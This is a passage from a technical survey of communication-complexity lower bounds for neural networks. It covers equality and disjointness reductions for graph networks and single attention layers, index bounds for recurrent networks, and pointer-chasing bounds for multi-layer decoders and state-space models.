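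The number of bits needed here depends on the number of rounds. In *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems* (2013), Sağlam and Tardos proved that a protocol with r rounds must send Ω(n log^(r) n) bits, where log^(r) is the logarithm applied r times. A one-round protocol therefore needs order n log n bits, although one equality test needs only a constant number. In *Certifying Equality With Limited Interaction* (2016), Brody, Chakrabarti and colleagues independently proved the same trade-off for protocols whose false-positive rate goes to zero as n grows.

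A protocol with O(n) bits consequently needs about log* n rounds, where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to get below 2. For networks with order n colours, Cui and colleagues obtain

d = Ω(D + min(log* n, n/(wp))).

This bound rules out networks of constant depth with messages of order log n bits, even if they are allowed to err. But it is too small to be of much use for any graph that could exist, because log* n is 3 for a thousand nodes, 4 for a million, and stays at 4 until n has more than 19,000 digits.

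A better analysis of the exists-equal problem would not strengthen the lower bound, because Sağlam and Tardos also gave a protocol that uses O(n) bits in about log* n rounds. Roughly, the parties test each position with a few hash bits, drop the positions found to differ, and run much longer tests on the few that remain. The tests grow exponentially longer each round, so few rounds are needed. The best construction by Cui and colleagues takes order D + n layers with messages of order log n bits, so at small diameter the true depth lies between log* n and n. Cui and colleagues also leave open what happens between order n colours and n²/p_f.

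### Parameters chosen for one graph

The equality bound also disappears if the parameters may depend on the graph. Cui and colleagues show that for every graph and every colouring the test can produce, a deterministic one-layer network exists with n colours and messages of log₂ n bits, rounded up. For 1,000 nodes, that means 1,000 colours and 10-bit messages, with no chance of error.

The construction gives each colour a code of log₂ n bits, which is enough because at most n colours occur in the graph. Every node sends its code to its neighbours and assembles its type from the codes it receives. At most n types occur, so the network can store a lookup table that assigns a different new colour to each type.

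The list contains types from both halves of the graph, so it depends on both x and y. The network is therefore not oblivious, and the reduction from equality doesn't apply to it.

Although such a list exists, the nodes may need a lot of communication to compute it. Cui and colleagues therefore study adaptation, in which a network starts from parameters chosen in advance and adjusts them to the graph. Each node initially knows only its own colour and edges, and is not given the correct new colours. If the adjustment uses a loss, a gradient or any other statistic of the graph, the nodes have to compute it by sending messages along edges. One round of adaptation may send O(dwp) bits across each edge and move information O(d) steps, about the same as a forward and a backward pass.

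On the graphs that encode equality, a network that never errs needs

r = Ω(D/d + m/(dwp))

rounds of adaptation. Alice and Bob can carry out the adaptation together, since the starting parameters and the procedure don't depend on their strings. Over r rounds and one final run of the network, they exchange O((r + 1)dwp) bits. They do this three times, once for each step of the test, and equality requires order m bits. The term D/d follows because information from one half has to reach the other.

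Multiplying the bound by d gives rd = Ω(D + m/(wp)), which is the same as the deterministic bound on depth. The communication that the finished network saves by having fewer layers must therefore happen during adaptation. For the graph with 99,999 nodes and a one-layer network with 41-bit messages, the nodes need at least 22,579 rounds to find parameters that work, assuming each round consists of one forward and one backward pass with messages of that length.

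This bound applies when each machine stores only part of the graph and has to communicate over its edges. Cui and colleagues note that their result doesn't limit algorithms that hold the whole graph in one memory. Such an algorithm can read off the types and write the list directly. The bound also doesn't cover adaptation that may occasionally fail. A network with enough colours can then draw a hash function at random, which takes no adaptation rounds.

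## One attention layer, and recurrent networks

An attention layer has no small cut between Alice's part and Bob's, since every position can attend to every other. But each position condenses the information it receives into a few short vectors, which Alice and Bob can compute together with little communication.

The layer reads a sequence of N tokens, such as words or numbers. A self-attention head turns each token i into a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. Its output at position i is a weighted average of all the values:

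output at i = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ)

This weighting, called softmax, gives the most weight to tokens whose keys align best with the query. A layer runs H heads in parallel, and a feedforward network then processes each position separately. Let m be the embedding dimension (the number of coordinates in each query, key and value) and p the precision. The bounds below hold even if the feedforward networks before and after the attention step can compute any function of a single position.

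### Sending the query

*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) studies a task called sparse averaging. Each token holds a vector and a list of s positions, and its output is the average of the vectors at those positions.

To encode disjointness on s-bit strings x and y, Bob fills two tokens for each bit of y. The first holds +1 if the bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and the second always holds −1. Alice controls one further token. For each bit of x, its list includes Bob's first token if the bit is 1 and his second if it is 0. The average at Alice's token is −1 if the strings share no 1, and at least −1 + 2/s if they do. An approximation with error at most 1/(2s) is enough to tell these cases apart. (The formula printed in the paper swaps Alice's two choices, which only inverts the bits of her string.)

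Alice sends Bob her token's query, along with its key and value, which also enter the sums. Each takes mp bits, for a total of 3mp. Bob knows every other token, so he can finish the computation. Disjointness on s bits requires s bits of communication, so 3mp ≥ s. At 16-bit precision, a head needs m ≥ 21 to average 1,000 positions.

The bound is nearly tight. Sanford and colleagues use random sign vectors as keys. If the width m is of order s log N, then for every set of s positions there is a query whose inner product is 1 with those keys and at most 1/2 with all others. Scaling up the query makes the softmax weights on the other positions negligible. The required width therefore depends mainly on how many positions a head must read at once, and sequence length adds only a logarithmic factor.

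### Exchanging partial sums

In the sparse averaging protocol, Alice holds a single token. If each party instead holds about half of the tokens, they can compute the softmax in pieces. Sanford and colleagues used this idea for matching triples, a task where the input is a list of N integers and the output at position i is 1 if xᵢ and two other numbers in the list add up to a multiple of M.

In the hard family, the first number is 0. Alice's token for bit i of her string holds i + 1 if the bit is 1, and 1 otherwise. Bob's token for bit i holds M − (i + 1) if his bit is 1, and 1 otherwise. For M = 10, Alice's string 101 becomes 2, 1, 4 and Bob's string 011 becomes 1, 7, 6. The numbers 0, 4 and 6 add up to 10 because both strings have a 1 in the third position. The output at the first position is 1 exactly when both strings have a 1 in the same position.

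Bhattamishra and colleagues later gave a version of the protocol that works however the parties divide the tokens. Both know the first token, so both know its query. For each head, they proceed as follows:

1. They exchange the largest score qᵢ · kⱼ among their own tokens and subtract the overall maximum from every score. All exponentials then lie between 0 and 1.
2. They exchange the sums of their exponentials, which take p + log N bits each. Both now know the denominator.
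3. Alice computes her tokens' share of the weighted average and sends it, which takes m numbers of about 2p bits. Bob adds his share.

Fixed-point sums don't depend on the order of addition, so the parties get the result the layer would have computed. They exchange on the order of m(p + log N)H bits in total. Sanford and colleagues have the parties exchange logarithms of the sums instead, and conclude that mpH must be at least of order N/log log N. Because disjointness is also hard for randomised protocols, mpH must be almost as large for a layer with random weights and a small chance of error.

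These bounds matter only for long sequences. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has a context length of 2,048 tokens and m = 128. At 16-bit precision, one head of this size accounts for about 4,200 bits in the protocol, but the hard family for that length encodes only 1,023 bits, so there is no contradiction. For a layer of 100 such heads, the protocol gives a contradiction only beyond about 840,000 tokens.

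Matching pairs is much easier than matching triples and takes one head with m = 3. The head places each number x on a circle at the angle 2πx/M. Its queries and keys make the score of xᵢ and xⱼ proportional to cos(2π(xᵢ + xⱼ)/M), which is largest exactly when the sum is a multiple of M. An added blank token with the maximum score and value 0 receives the attention when there is no match.

With a second layer, a small transformer can therefore solve the hard family for triples. Since the first number is 0, a triple that includes it reduces to a pair among the other numbers. The first layer marks every token that belongs to such a pair, and in the second layer the first position checks for marks. Two layers with m = 3 also find triples in which two of the numbers are neighbours in the list. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that unrestricted triples stay hard for deeper transformers.

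### Paths of length two

Disjointness can also be encoded as a graph problem, with two nodes, s and t, and n middle nodes. The string x determines which middle nodes are neighbours of s, and y determines which are neighbours of t. A path of length 2 joins s to t, through a common neighbour, exactly when the strings share a 1. A single attention layer that reads a list of edges therefore can't decide whether two nodes have a common neighbour unless mpH grows almost linearly with n.

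A message-passing network on the same graph needs only two layers and one-bit messages. In the first layer, s sends a marker to its neighbours, and in the second, they pass it on to t. Each middle node does its own part of the comparison, so no single node has to hold both strings. Two attention layers can work the same way. In the first layer, the token for an edge between node i and t checks whether there is also an edge between s and i. In the second, one position checks whether this is true for any token.

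### Counting, prediction and larger matches

The partial-sum argument gives similar bounds for more familiar tasks. One is counting how often the most frequent token occurs, which Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues studied in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024). Alice and Bob each write the elements of their own set as tokens and fill the gaps with tokens that occur only once. The highest count is 2 if the sets overlap and 1 otherwise. For a vocabulary of V tokens, one layer therefore needs mpH to be at least of order min(V, N).

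One head with m = V is enough if the feedforward network is wide, because the head can give each token its own coordinate and average them into a histogram. Two layers can work with a much smaller m. Yehudai and colleagues show that one layer can count the copies of a given token with m just above log V, although its feedforward network needs width of order N. If every position counts its own token in this way, a second layer can pick out the largest count. However, a separate geometric argument shows that any network with m smaller than V, whatever its depth, must be very sensitive to small changes in its input, and increasingly so as N grows.

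In the same paper's experiments, small transformers trained from scratch lost accuracy once the vocabulary size V exceeded the embedding dimension m. The communication bound can't explain this threshold, because it allows V to exceed m by a factor of about pH. A more likely cause is that crowded embeddings are hard to tell apart.

Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, considered prediction from context. To compute the conditional 3-gram, a network finds the earlier places where the last three symbols occurred and reports how often each symbol came next. For sequences over three symbols, a single layer that does this to within an error of 1/(3N) must satisfy

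2pH + mp + 2 ≥ N/3.

At 16-bit precision and N = 30,000, m + 2H must be at least 625. The number of heads adds to m instead of multiplying it, which is consistent with a protocol in which Alice sums her share of all the heads' outputs and sends a single vector. Two attention layers can compute the 3-gram with m = 19, three heads in the first layer, and precision of order log N. Three layers with one head each are enough even if the context is longer than three symbols.

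*Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound for triples to matching any fixed number k ≥ 3 of items. It reduces from disjointness with k − 1 parties and again concludes that mpH must be at least of order N/log log N. However, the paper's conclusion section lists an unconditional bound for general k as future work.

Two parties are enough if M is a sufficiently large multiple of N. Each token has a label in its leading digits, with one label for Alice's tokens, one for Bob's, and one for each of k − 3 extra tokens that both parties know. The first number is chosen so that its sum with k − 1 others can be a multiple of M only if each label occurs exactly once among those others. The task is then to decide whether one of Alice's numbers cancels one of Bob's, as it was for triples. A small network with two attention layers also solves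 these inputs, so they separate one layer from two for every k.

### How many bits of precision

The bounds so far limit only the product mpH, so a network could meet them with more heads, wider vectors or higher precision. In *Every Bit Counts*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) fixed the first two by giving a layer one head whose values are single numbers. They asked how much precision the layer needs to decide whether two n-bit strings are equal.

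The head's output is one number divided by another. Alice can send her shares of the numerator and denominator in 2p bits, so a layer that always decides correctly whether two n-bit strings are equal needs 2p ≥ n. For odd n, Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that p = ⌈n/2⌉ is enough, so 15-bit strings need exactly p = 8. They assume that x ≤ y when the strings are read as binary numbers, and they repeat some bits and add padding tokens. The bound 2p ≥ n still holds under this assumption, because a protocol with too few bits wrongly answers "equal" on both (x, y) and (y, x) for some x ≠ y, and one of those pairs satisfies the assumption.

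The construction uses the numerator for the first half of the strings and the denominator for the second half. In an example with n = 5 and 3-bit numbers, the numbers range from −3 to 3.

- The numerator is the first three bits of x minus the first three bits of y, plus 1. It is 1 if they agree and at most 0 if they don't.
- The denominator is the last two bits of x, inverted, plus the last two bits of y. If the strings are both 10110, it is 1 + 2 = 3. If y is 10111, it is 1 + 3 = 4, which overflows.

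The padding and repeated bits keep the intermediate sums in range.

This threshold applies only to layers that are correct on every pair. Suppose each position has a random weight between 0 and 999, and the head adds the weights where x has a 1 and subtracts them where y has a 1. The total is 0 if the strings are equal. If they differ, it is 0 with probability at most 1/1,000. For 100-bit strings, the sum fits in 18 bits, while a layer that makes no errors needs 50.

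Chakrabarti and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers with two heads and embedding dimension 4 on equality, then rounded the trained weights. Their theory rules out perfect accuracy when H(m + 1)p is less than the string length. Accuracy is averaged over ten training runs, and guessing gives 50%.

| Precision | H(m + 1)p | 15-bit strings | 100-bit strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bits | 120 | 99.99% | 95.0% |
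| 8 bits | 80 | 100% | 94.2% |
| 6 bits | 60 | 86.5% | 71.2% |
| 4 bits | 40 | 72.4% | 58.7% |

Accuracy falls as precision is reduced, but not at the threshold the theorem would suggest. At 4 bits the network does poorly on 15-bit strings, although 40 is well above 15. At 8 bits it scores 94% on 100-bit strings, although 80 is below 100. The results also varied widely between runs, so they mostly show that rounding damages a trained network, which can happen well above the bound.

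Bhattamishra and colleagues show that two layers can compute equality with width and precision of only order log N. In the first layer, each position in the second half of the input looks up its counterpart in the first half and compares the two bits. The second layer averages the mismatches. The same design works for disjointness.

### The hidden state as a message

If Alice holds the first part of a sequence and Bob holds the rest, Alice can run a recurrent network on her part and send Bob its running memory, called the hidden state. Bob can then finish the computation. The hidden state has m coordinates of p bits each, and only Alice sends a message, so mp must be at least the one-way communication complexity of the problem.

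One-way communication can require far more bits than two-way communication. In the index problem, Alice has N bits, Bob has a position i, and Bob must output Alice's i-th bit. If both can send messages, Bob sends i in about log N bits and Alice replies with one bit. If only Alice can send messages, she needs N bits, because with fewer, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would answer wrongly for one of them at a position where they differ.

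A recurrent network that reads N bits and then a position, and must output the bit at that position, therefore needs a hidden state of at least N bits. A state of 4,096 coordinates at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, so it can't do this for every sequence of 65,537 bits. The bound holds for any update rule, so it covers LSTMs, state-space models such as Mamba, and attention without the softmax. Stacking recurrent layers helps only by increasing the total state size. The bound depends on the order of the input. If the position comes first, the network only has to store it until the right bit arrives, which takes about log N bits.

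One attention layer solves the lookup with width of order log N. Each position gets a random-looking key, nearly orthogonal to all the others, and the query for position i points along that position's key.

| Task on N symbols | One attention layer | Two attention layers | Recurrent hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a position | width O(log N) | width O(log N) | at least N bits |
| Equality or disjointness of the two halves | mH at least of order N/(p + log N) | width O(log N) | at least N/2 bits |
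| Find the label of the nearest earlier point | not known in 2024 | width O(log N) | at least N/2 bits |
| Check brackets nested at most two deep | mH at least of order N/(p + log N) | small networks suffice | 3 bits |

The last row reverses the ranking. Bhattamishra and colleagues consider strings with two types of bracket, such as ([])(), that never have more than two brackets open at once. An automaton with seven states can check them, so a recurrent network needs only three bits of memory. If Alice has the first half of the string, she needs to report at most two open brackets.

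For an attention layer, the input can be split between Alice and Bob in any way. Here Alice gets the odd positions and Bob the even ones. Exactly one bracket is open after every odd position of a valid string, so the symbols at the odd positions determine all the others. For example, if the symbol at an odd position is a closing square bracket, the symbol just before it must be an opening square bracket. There are 2^(N−1) valid strings of length N, and replacing Bob's half of one with Bob's half of another always gives an invalid string. Deciding validity therefore takes at least N − 1 bits of communication.

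A recurrent network that reads the input twice can solve the index problem by storing the position on the first pass and finding the bit on the second. Disjointness stays hard with a second pass, because it is hard even when both parties can send messages. Sanford and colleagues use disjointness to prove that a recurrent network needs (N − 1)/2 bits of memory for sparse averaging, even when each list contains a single position. With r passes, Alice and Bob send each other the state 2r − 1 times, so the memory can shrink by at most that factor.

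Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained these networks in 2024 on position lookup with 64 different symbols. One-layer transformers of width 64 reached near-perfect accuracy within a few thousand training steps for sequences of up to 400 symbols. Recurrent networks with up to six layers and states of up to 256 coordinates became less accurate beyond 100 symbols. The bound doesn't account for this failure, because the networks with 256-coordinate states had enough room for the sequence but did not learn to store it. Storing 400 such symbols takes 2,400 bits, and a single state of that size holds 4,096 even at 16-bit precision.

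## Networks with several attention layers

One attention layer needs a large width to decide equality or disjointness, but two small layers are enough. A lower bound for deeper transformers therefore needs a harder task. It also needs a different protocol, because the protocol used for the one-layer bounds requires too much communication after the first layer.

In that protocol, Alice and Bob compute the output at a single position, and each knows the keys and values of the tokens they hold. This is no longer true in a second layer, because its keys and values are computed from the first layer's outputs, and the output at each of Bob's positions is an average over the whole sequence, including Alice's tokens. Bob can't compute his share of any sum until the parties have evaluated the first layer at every one of his positions. At about 4,200 bits per position for a head of GPT-3's size, this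 takes 4.2 million bits if Bob holds 1,000 tokens. Sending Bob's 1,000 tokens to Alice would take 16,000 bits for a vocabulary of 65,536.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first lower bound for transformers with more than one layer that doesn't rest on an unproven conjecture. It applies to decoders, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Almost every prominent language model uses this rule, called causal masking. The hard task is a form of pointer chasing, in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

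### Pointer chasing

Alice and Bob each hold a table of N numbers, each from 1 to N. They start at the first entry of Alice's table. The number there points to an entry of Bob's table, which points to an entry of Alice's, and so on for k steps. The task is to find the last number. Christos Papadimitriou and Michael Sipser introduced the problem in 1984.

Here is an instance with N = 4 and k = 3:

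| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's table | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Bob's table | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Alice's first entry is 3, Bob's third entry is 2, and Alice's second entry is 1, so the answer is 1. If the parties take turns, with Alice first, they send 3, 2 and 1 in three rounds of two bits each, counting the announcement of the answer.

If they have only two rounds, Alice speaks once and Bob then announces the answer. Alice must send her message without knowing which of her entries matters. As in the index problem, the message must therefore identify her entire table, which takes N log₂ N bits. For N = 1,024, two rounds take more than 10,000 bits, compared with 30 bits in total for three rounds.

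For longer chains, *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (Viola, 2025) gives a one-page proof that a deterministic protocol with one round too few needs at least N/8 bits, even to find a single bit of the last pointer. The proof fixes the most common first message and keeps only the tables that produce it. A short message determines few entries, so the next pointer can still lead to an entry that the listener knows almost nothing about. This leaves the same problem with one step and one round fewer. Repeating the argument uses up all the rounds before the answer is determined.

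Protocols that may err can save a round. Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson found a randomised protocol with k − 1 rounds in which the parties first exchange their entries at 10N/k random positions. When the chain reaches one of these positions, both parties know the next pointer and can skip a message. With a million entries and 100 steps, they exchange 100,000 entries each, or about 4 million bits together, compared with about 2,000 bits for the ordinary 100-round protocol. On random tables, the chain misses all the shared positions with a probability of about 0.003%.

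This protocol is close to optimal. In *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*, Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024) proved that any protocol with k − 1 rounds needs Ω(N/k + k) bits, even if it is right only two thirds of the time. This leaves a gap of a factor of about log N, which they conjectured a better protocol could close. In *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction*, Fischer, Oshman and colleagues (2025) disproved this for long chains. They showed that following k steps takes Ω(k log(N/k)) bits, however many rounds the parties use. The factor of log N is therefore necessary when k is a fixed power of N between √N and N.

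The same trade-off holds for a machine that reads its input in batches. According to *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4* (2025), following a chain through k tables of m entries takes k reads in k rounds, and each round removed adds exactly m − 1 reads. With five tables of 1,000 entries, the machine needs five reads in five rounds, or 1,004 reads in four.

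### Autoregressive communication

An attention layer resembles a round of pointer chasing, because a position can look up an entry only if earlier layers have supplied the entry's index. To prove a theorem based on this resemblance, Chen and colleagues needed a protocol that simulates a decoder with little communication. Below, L is the number of layers, H the number of heads, d the embedding dimension of each head (m in the one-layer bounds), p the precision and n the number of tokens in the prompt. Width means the product Hdp.

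Chen and colleagues cut the prompt into L + 2 consecutive parts and give each part to one player. Player L holds the beginning of the prompt and player −1 holds the last token. Each layer corresponds to one epoch of communication:

1. Every player sends everything they know to all players who hold earlier parts. These messages are free.
2. The players with the earlier parts reply. A reply may have at most 2Hdp bits for each token that its recipient holds.
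3. The recipients keep the replies, but the players who sent them forget everything they heard in step 1.

After L epochs, player −1 must give the answer. Chen and colleagues call this model autoregressive communication.

The players can run any decoder of width Hdp in this way. As in the one-layer protocol, each reply contains the sender's partial sums for the softmax, which the recipient combines into the layer's output. These sums take H(dp + p) ≤ 2Hdp bits for each of the recipient's tokens.

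Causal masking justifies the forgetting in step 3. The vectors at earlier positions never depend on later text, so the players who hold those positions don't need to remember any of it. Without forgetting, the bound would fail, because player L would know the whole prompt after the first epoch and could send the answer to player −1 in the second.

### Composing functions

The hard task, L-sequential function composition, gives a decoder L lookup tables, z_L to z_1, starting with the longest. After them come a starting number z₀ and a final token that contains L − 1 further numbers, w₁ to w_(L−1). The decoder must compute

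i₀ = z₀, i₁ = z₁(i₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), …, i_L = z_L(w_(L−1), i_(L−1))

and output i_L.

For L = 2, a small prompt could be 3 4 2 1, then 2 1, then 2, then 2. The first four numbers are the entries of z₂ for the pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). The next two are the entries of z₁, followed by z₀ = 2 and w₁ = 2. The second entry of z₁ is 1, so i₁ = 1. The entry of z₂ for the pair (2, 1) is 2, so the answer is 2.

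Three layers can solve this for tables of any size. The last token retrieves z₀ in the first layer, i₁ in the second and i₂ in the third. Two small layers aren't enough when the tables are long. After the first layer, the token for z₀ may hold i₁ and the last token holds w₁, but no token holds both. In the second layer the last token can copy i₁, but its query to the long table can use only what it held before that layer. The token for z₀ could use i₁ to search the long table, but it would need the entries for every possible w₁, which don't fit in 2Hdp bits.

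The extra numbers w prevent the network from composing the tables too early. Without w₁, each token of z₁ could use its own value to look up the matching entry of z₂ in the first layer, and the last token could finish the computation in the second. The tables also have to get much shorter towards the end of the prompt, because otherwise a player could have as many tokens as an earlier player and copy that player's whole table.

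### How the bound depends on depth

Chen and colleagues prove that an L-layer decoder can't solve L-sequential composition on every prompt of n tokens if

Hdp ≤ n^(1/16^L).

This lower bound holds for L up to roughly log log n. With L + 1 layers, a constant number of heads, precision of order log n and an embedding dimension polylogarithmic in n are enough. One extra layer therefore reduces the required width from a power of n to polylogarithmic in n.

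But the power shrinks quickly as L grows, from 1/256 for two layers to 1/4,096 for three and 1/65,536 for four. A single head with 64 coordinates at 16 bits has width 1,024. The theorem rules it out for two layers only once the prompt reaches about 10^771 tokens, and for three layers only at about 10^12,330. So the result shows that width must grow with prompt length when depth is fixed, but no prompt that could exist is long enough for it to rule out a decoder.

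Chen and colleagues keep two sets of possible contents, one for the longest tables, z_ℓ to z_L, and one for the rest of the prompt. After ℓ epochs, the players who hold the rest of the prompt have received the same replies for every choice of long tables in the first set. To get from ℓ to ℓ + 1, Chen and colleagues keep many versions of z_ℓ and move them to the second set. They then keep only the remaining long tables that produce the most common replies in the next epoch.

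This selection discards few enough tables because the players with the rest of the prompt can't yet tell the versions of z_ℓ apart. They make the same requests in the next epoch for every version, so a single choice of replies covers all versions. In the end, many possible versions of z_L remain, and player −1 receives the same replies for all of them, so it must give the same answer for all of them. For these answers to be correct, the versions would have to agree on all of the many entries of z_L that the kept prompts lead to, and there are too many versions for that.

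*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the argument to networks that also contain linear attention layers, which need less computation and replace the softmax with running sums. L − 1 ordinary layers still can't solve the task when 2^(3L²) linear layers (about 134 million for L = 3) follow each of them. The bound weakens about as fast as before, since the hard prompts for a network of width Hdp can have up to (Hdp)^(4·16^L) tokens.

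### Encoders and written-out steps

In an encoder, every position can attend to the whole sequence, so the numbers w no longer prevent the shortcut. The first layer copies them to every position. Each token of a table can then look up the next step, and every further layer doubles the number of steps composed. Chen and colleagues construct such an encoder with at most 2 log₂ L + 1 layers. For L = 16, that is nine layers, while a decoder of polylogarithmic width needs 17.

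The protocol doesn't cover encoders, because the players with earlier parts of the input would have to remember what later players sent. A similar bound for encoders would also imply circuit lower bounds that nobody knows how to prove.

A decoder can also avoid the bound by writing out intermediate results, which is called chain of thought. A one-layer decoder can append i₀, i₁, i₂ and so on to the prompt as new tokens. The network runs again for each new token, so each lookup can use the previous result. The task then takes about L written tokens and only polylogarithmic width. This 2024 result was the first proof of an advantage from chain of thought that did not rely on a complexity conjecture.

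Lower bounds can also apply to the number of tokens a network writes. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) shows that two attention layers can answer questions with up to n sub-questions by writing one token per sub-question, while an earlier construction needed order n² tokens. With finite precision, order n tokens are also necessary. Without the precision limit, the best known lower bound in 2025 was order log n.

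In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy on the AIME and MATH-500 mathematics problems when the experimenters erased the models' chain of thought. The composition theorem can't explain this drop because the prompts are so short, and models trained to work with a chain of thought would probably do badly without one anyway.

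### State-space models

A state-space model is a recurrent network with a restricted update rule. At each token, a layer multiplies its hidden state by a matrix and adds a vector. The matrix and vector may depend on the layer's current input, but not on the state.

*On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies L-layer models on a simpler version of the task. The input gives a starting number a and then the tables of K functions, f₁ to f_K, with N entries each. The model must output f_K(…f₂(f₁(a))…). Treating the hidden state as a message gives almost no bound here, because a recurrent network with an unrestricted update rule needs only order log N bits of memory. It stores the current pointer and replaces it when it reaches the right entry.

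The state of a state-space layer can't influence its own update, so a pointer in the state can't determine which entry the same layer picks out. The next layer has to do that. Zubić and colleagues use this restriction to build a protocol with K players, each holding one table. In any layer, a table's effect on the state amounts to one matrix and one vector, so a player can describe it in O(d²p) bits, where d is the dimension of the state. Each layer takes one round, in which every player sends this description to all later players.

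Zubić and colleagues apply the pointer-chasing bound by giving Alice the odd-numbered tables and Bob the even-numbered ones. In the original protocol all players speak at once in each round, but Alice and Bob can take turns and combine some of their messages. Bob's first message depends only on his own tables, and his second depends on Alice's first, so he can send both after hearing from her. Alice can then send her second and third messages together, and so on. This turns L simultaneous rounds into L + 1 alternating messages, which are too few to follow K pointers one at a time if K is at least L + 3.

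If the players' messages have at most c bits each, the merged messages have at most Kc bits each, or (L + 1)Kc in total. By the bound of Mao and colleagues, this total must be at least of order N/K. Hence, whenever K ≥ L + 3 and K − L is odd,

c = Ω(N/((L + 1)K²)),

and d²p must be at least of this order too. For K = L + 3, this gives d²p = Ω(N/L³). As Fischer and colleagues point out, the proof by Mao and colleagues assumes exactly k − 1 rounds, and for protocols with fewer rounds only the term N/k remains. The bound for state-space models uses only that term, so it still holds.

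This bound weakens much more slowly with depth than the one for decoders. With four layers and seven functions, it is N/245 up to a constant factor, while the decoder bound is the 65,536th root of n. It also covers models that may err with probability up to one third, whereas the decoder bound applies to deterministic networks that are always right.

K + 1 layers can compose K functions even if each layer's state is a single number of order log N bits. While the table of f_i passes, layer i lets through only the entry that its stored pointer selects, and layer i + 1 adds up what it receives. With states this small, an L-layer model can therefore compose L − 1 functions but not L + 3, and the cases of L, L + 1 and L + 2 functions are open. Zubić and colleagues prove the upper bound for a general model, so a particular architecture such as Mamba may not be able to carry out the construction.

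Written-out steps help a state-space model only if it writes them while reading the input. If it writes them after the whole input, the lower bound doesn't change, because the last player can compute every further step without communication. A transformer can attend to the tables again at that point, but a state-space model has kept only its hidden states. If the state-space model may write one token after each input token, a single layer with order log N bits of state is enough for any number of functions. The written token carries the state back into the layer as an input, so the layer can use its pointer.

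### Shallow quantum circuits

Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, used the decoder bound to find a function that is easy for shallow quantum circuits but hard for small decoders of constant depth. They looked for a function with a single correct output because the protocol doesn't suit tasks with many acceptable long outputs. It lets each player receive a number of bits proportional to their own input, which is enough to produce an output of about that length.

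Arunachalam and colleagues started from sequential composition, which they call the iterated index function. A quantum circuit can look up an entry quickly if it has many copies of the index, but unlike a classical circuit it can't copy bits for free, so they put many copies of the whole problem into the input. The function outputs the usual answer if all copies agree and 0 otherwise. A quantum circuit of one- and two-qubit gates with depth of order log log n, followed by one AND gate, computes this function. A decoder with a constant number of layers needs width n^Ω(1) to compute the same function.

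The original problem is the special case in which all copies agree, so the hardness result still holds, although the longer input makes the bound polynomially weaker. The decoder is not allowed to write out intermediate steps, and Arunachalam and colleagues think it entirely possible that a reasonable number of such steps would make the problem easy.

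## What the reductions share and what they cannot prove

The reductions so far start from a few communication problems and differ mainly in how they split a network between the parties. In the table, n is the number of input bits or graph nodes, N is the length of a sequence, and L is the number of layers in a decoder or state-space model.

| Network and task | Communication problem | How the inputs enter | What crosses between the parties | Bound | What removes the bound |
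|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, inner product | Inner product modulo 2 | Each party holds half of the input bits | About log n bits per neuron | Ω(n/log n) neurons | Smooth neurons with unlimited precision |
| Graph network, 4-cycles | Set disjointness | Each bit keeps or deletes an edge | Messages on n/2 edges | dw = Ω(√n/log n) | An arbitrary pooling step |
| Graph network, diameter | Set disjointness | Each bit adds or omits a shortcut | Messages on about 2 log₂ n edges | dw = Ω(n/log² n) | An arbitrary pooling step |
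| Graph network, one WL step | Equality | Each party's string sets the edges in its half | Messages on one edge | d = Ω(D + m/(wp)) for m edges | A small chance of error, or parameters chosen for the graph |
| Graph network, naming a graph | None: the proof counts answers | Each party holds half of the graph | Messages on one edge | Capacity Ω(n²) | A yes-or-no question |
| One attention layer, matching triples | Set disjointness | Each party writes its bits as tokens | Partial sums for each head | mpH of order N/log log N | A second layer |
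| Recurrent network, position lookup | Index | Alice's bits come first, Bob's position last | The hidden state, once | A state of N bits | Putting the position first |
| Decoder, composing functions | Pointer chasing | Tables in consecutive parts of the prompt | Partial sums for each position | Width above N^(1/16^L) | One more layer, or written-out steps |
| State-space model, composing L + 3 functions | Pointer chasing | One table per player | One matrix and one vector per layer | State dimension squared times p is Ω(N/L³) | Steps written while reading |

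### Thin cuts and problems that stay hard

For graphs, the depth bound is roughly the number of bits that the two halves encode per cut edge, divided by the bandwidth. The 4-cycle graph encodes about √n bits per cut edge, the diameter graph about n/log n, and the graph for identical subgraph detection about n². A graph on n nodes can encode only on the order of n² bits, so a cut with on the order of n edges can't give more than a linear bound. Nobody had proved a super-linear CONGEST bound for a natural problem before Abboud and colleagues built graphs with logarithmic cuts.

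Each of the other networks has a comparable bottleneck instead of a cut. A recurrent network compresses everything it has read into its hidden state, and an attention head reduces all its tokens to a few sums.

Equality is the only problem in the table that randomness makes easy, and the bound that comes from it no longer holds if the network may occasionally err. For a variant of identical subgraph detection, Abboud and colleagues prove that deterministic algorithms need Ω(n²) rounds, but give a randomised algorithm that takes a constant number. Their Ω(n²/log n)-round bound for detecting a cycle of a given weight also holds for randomised algorithms.

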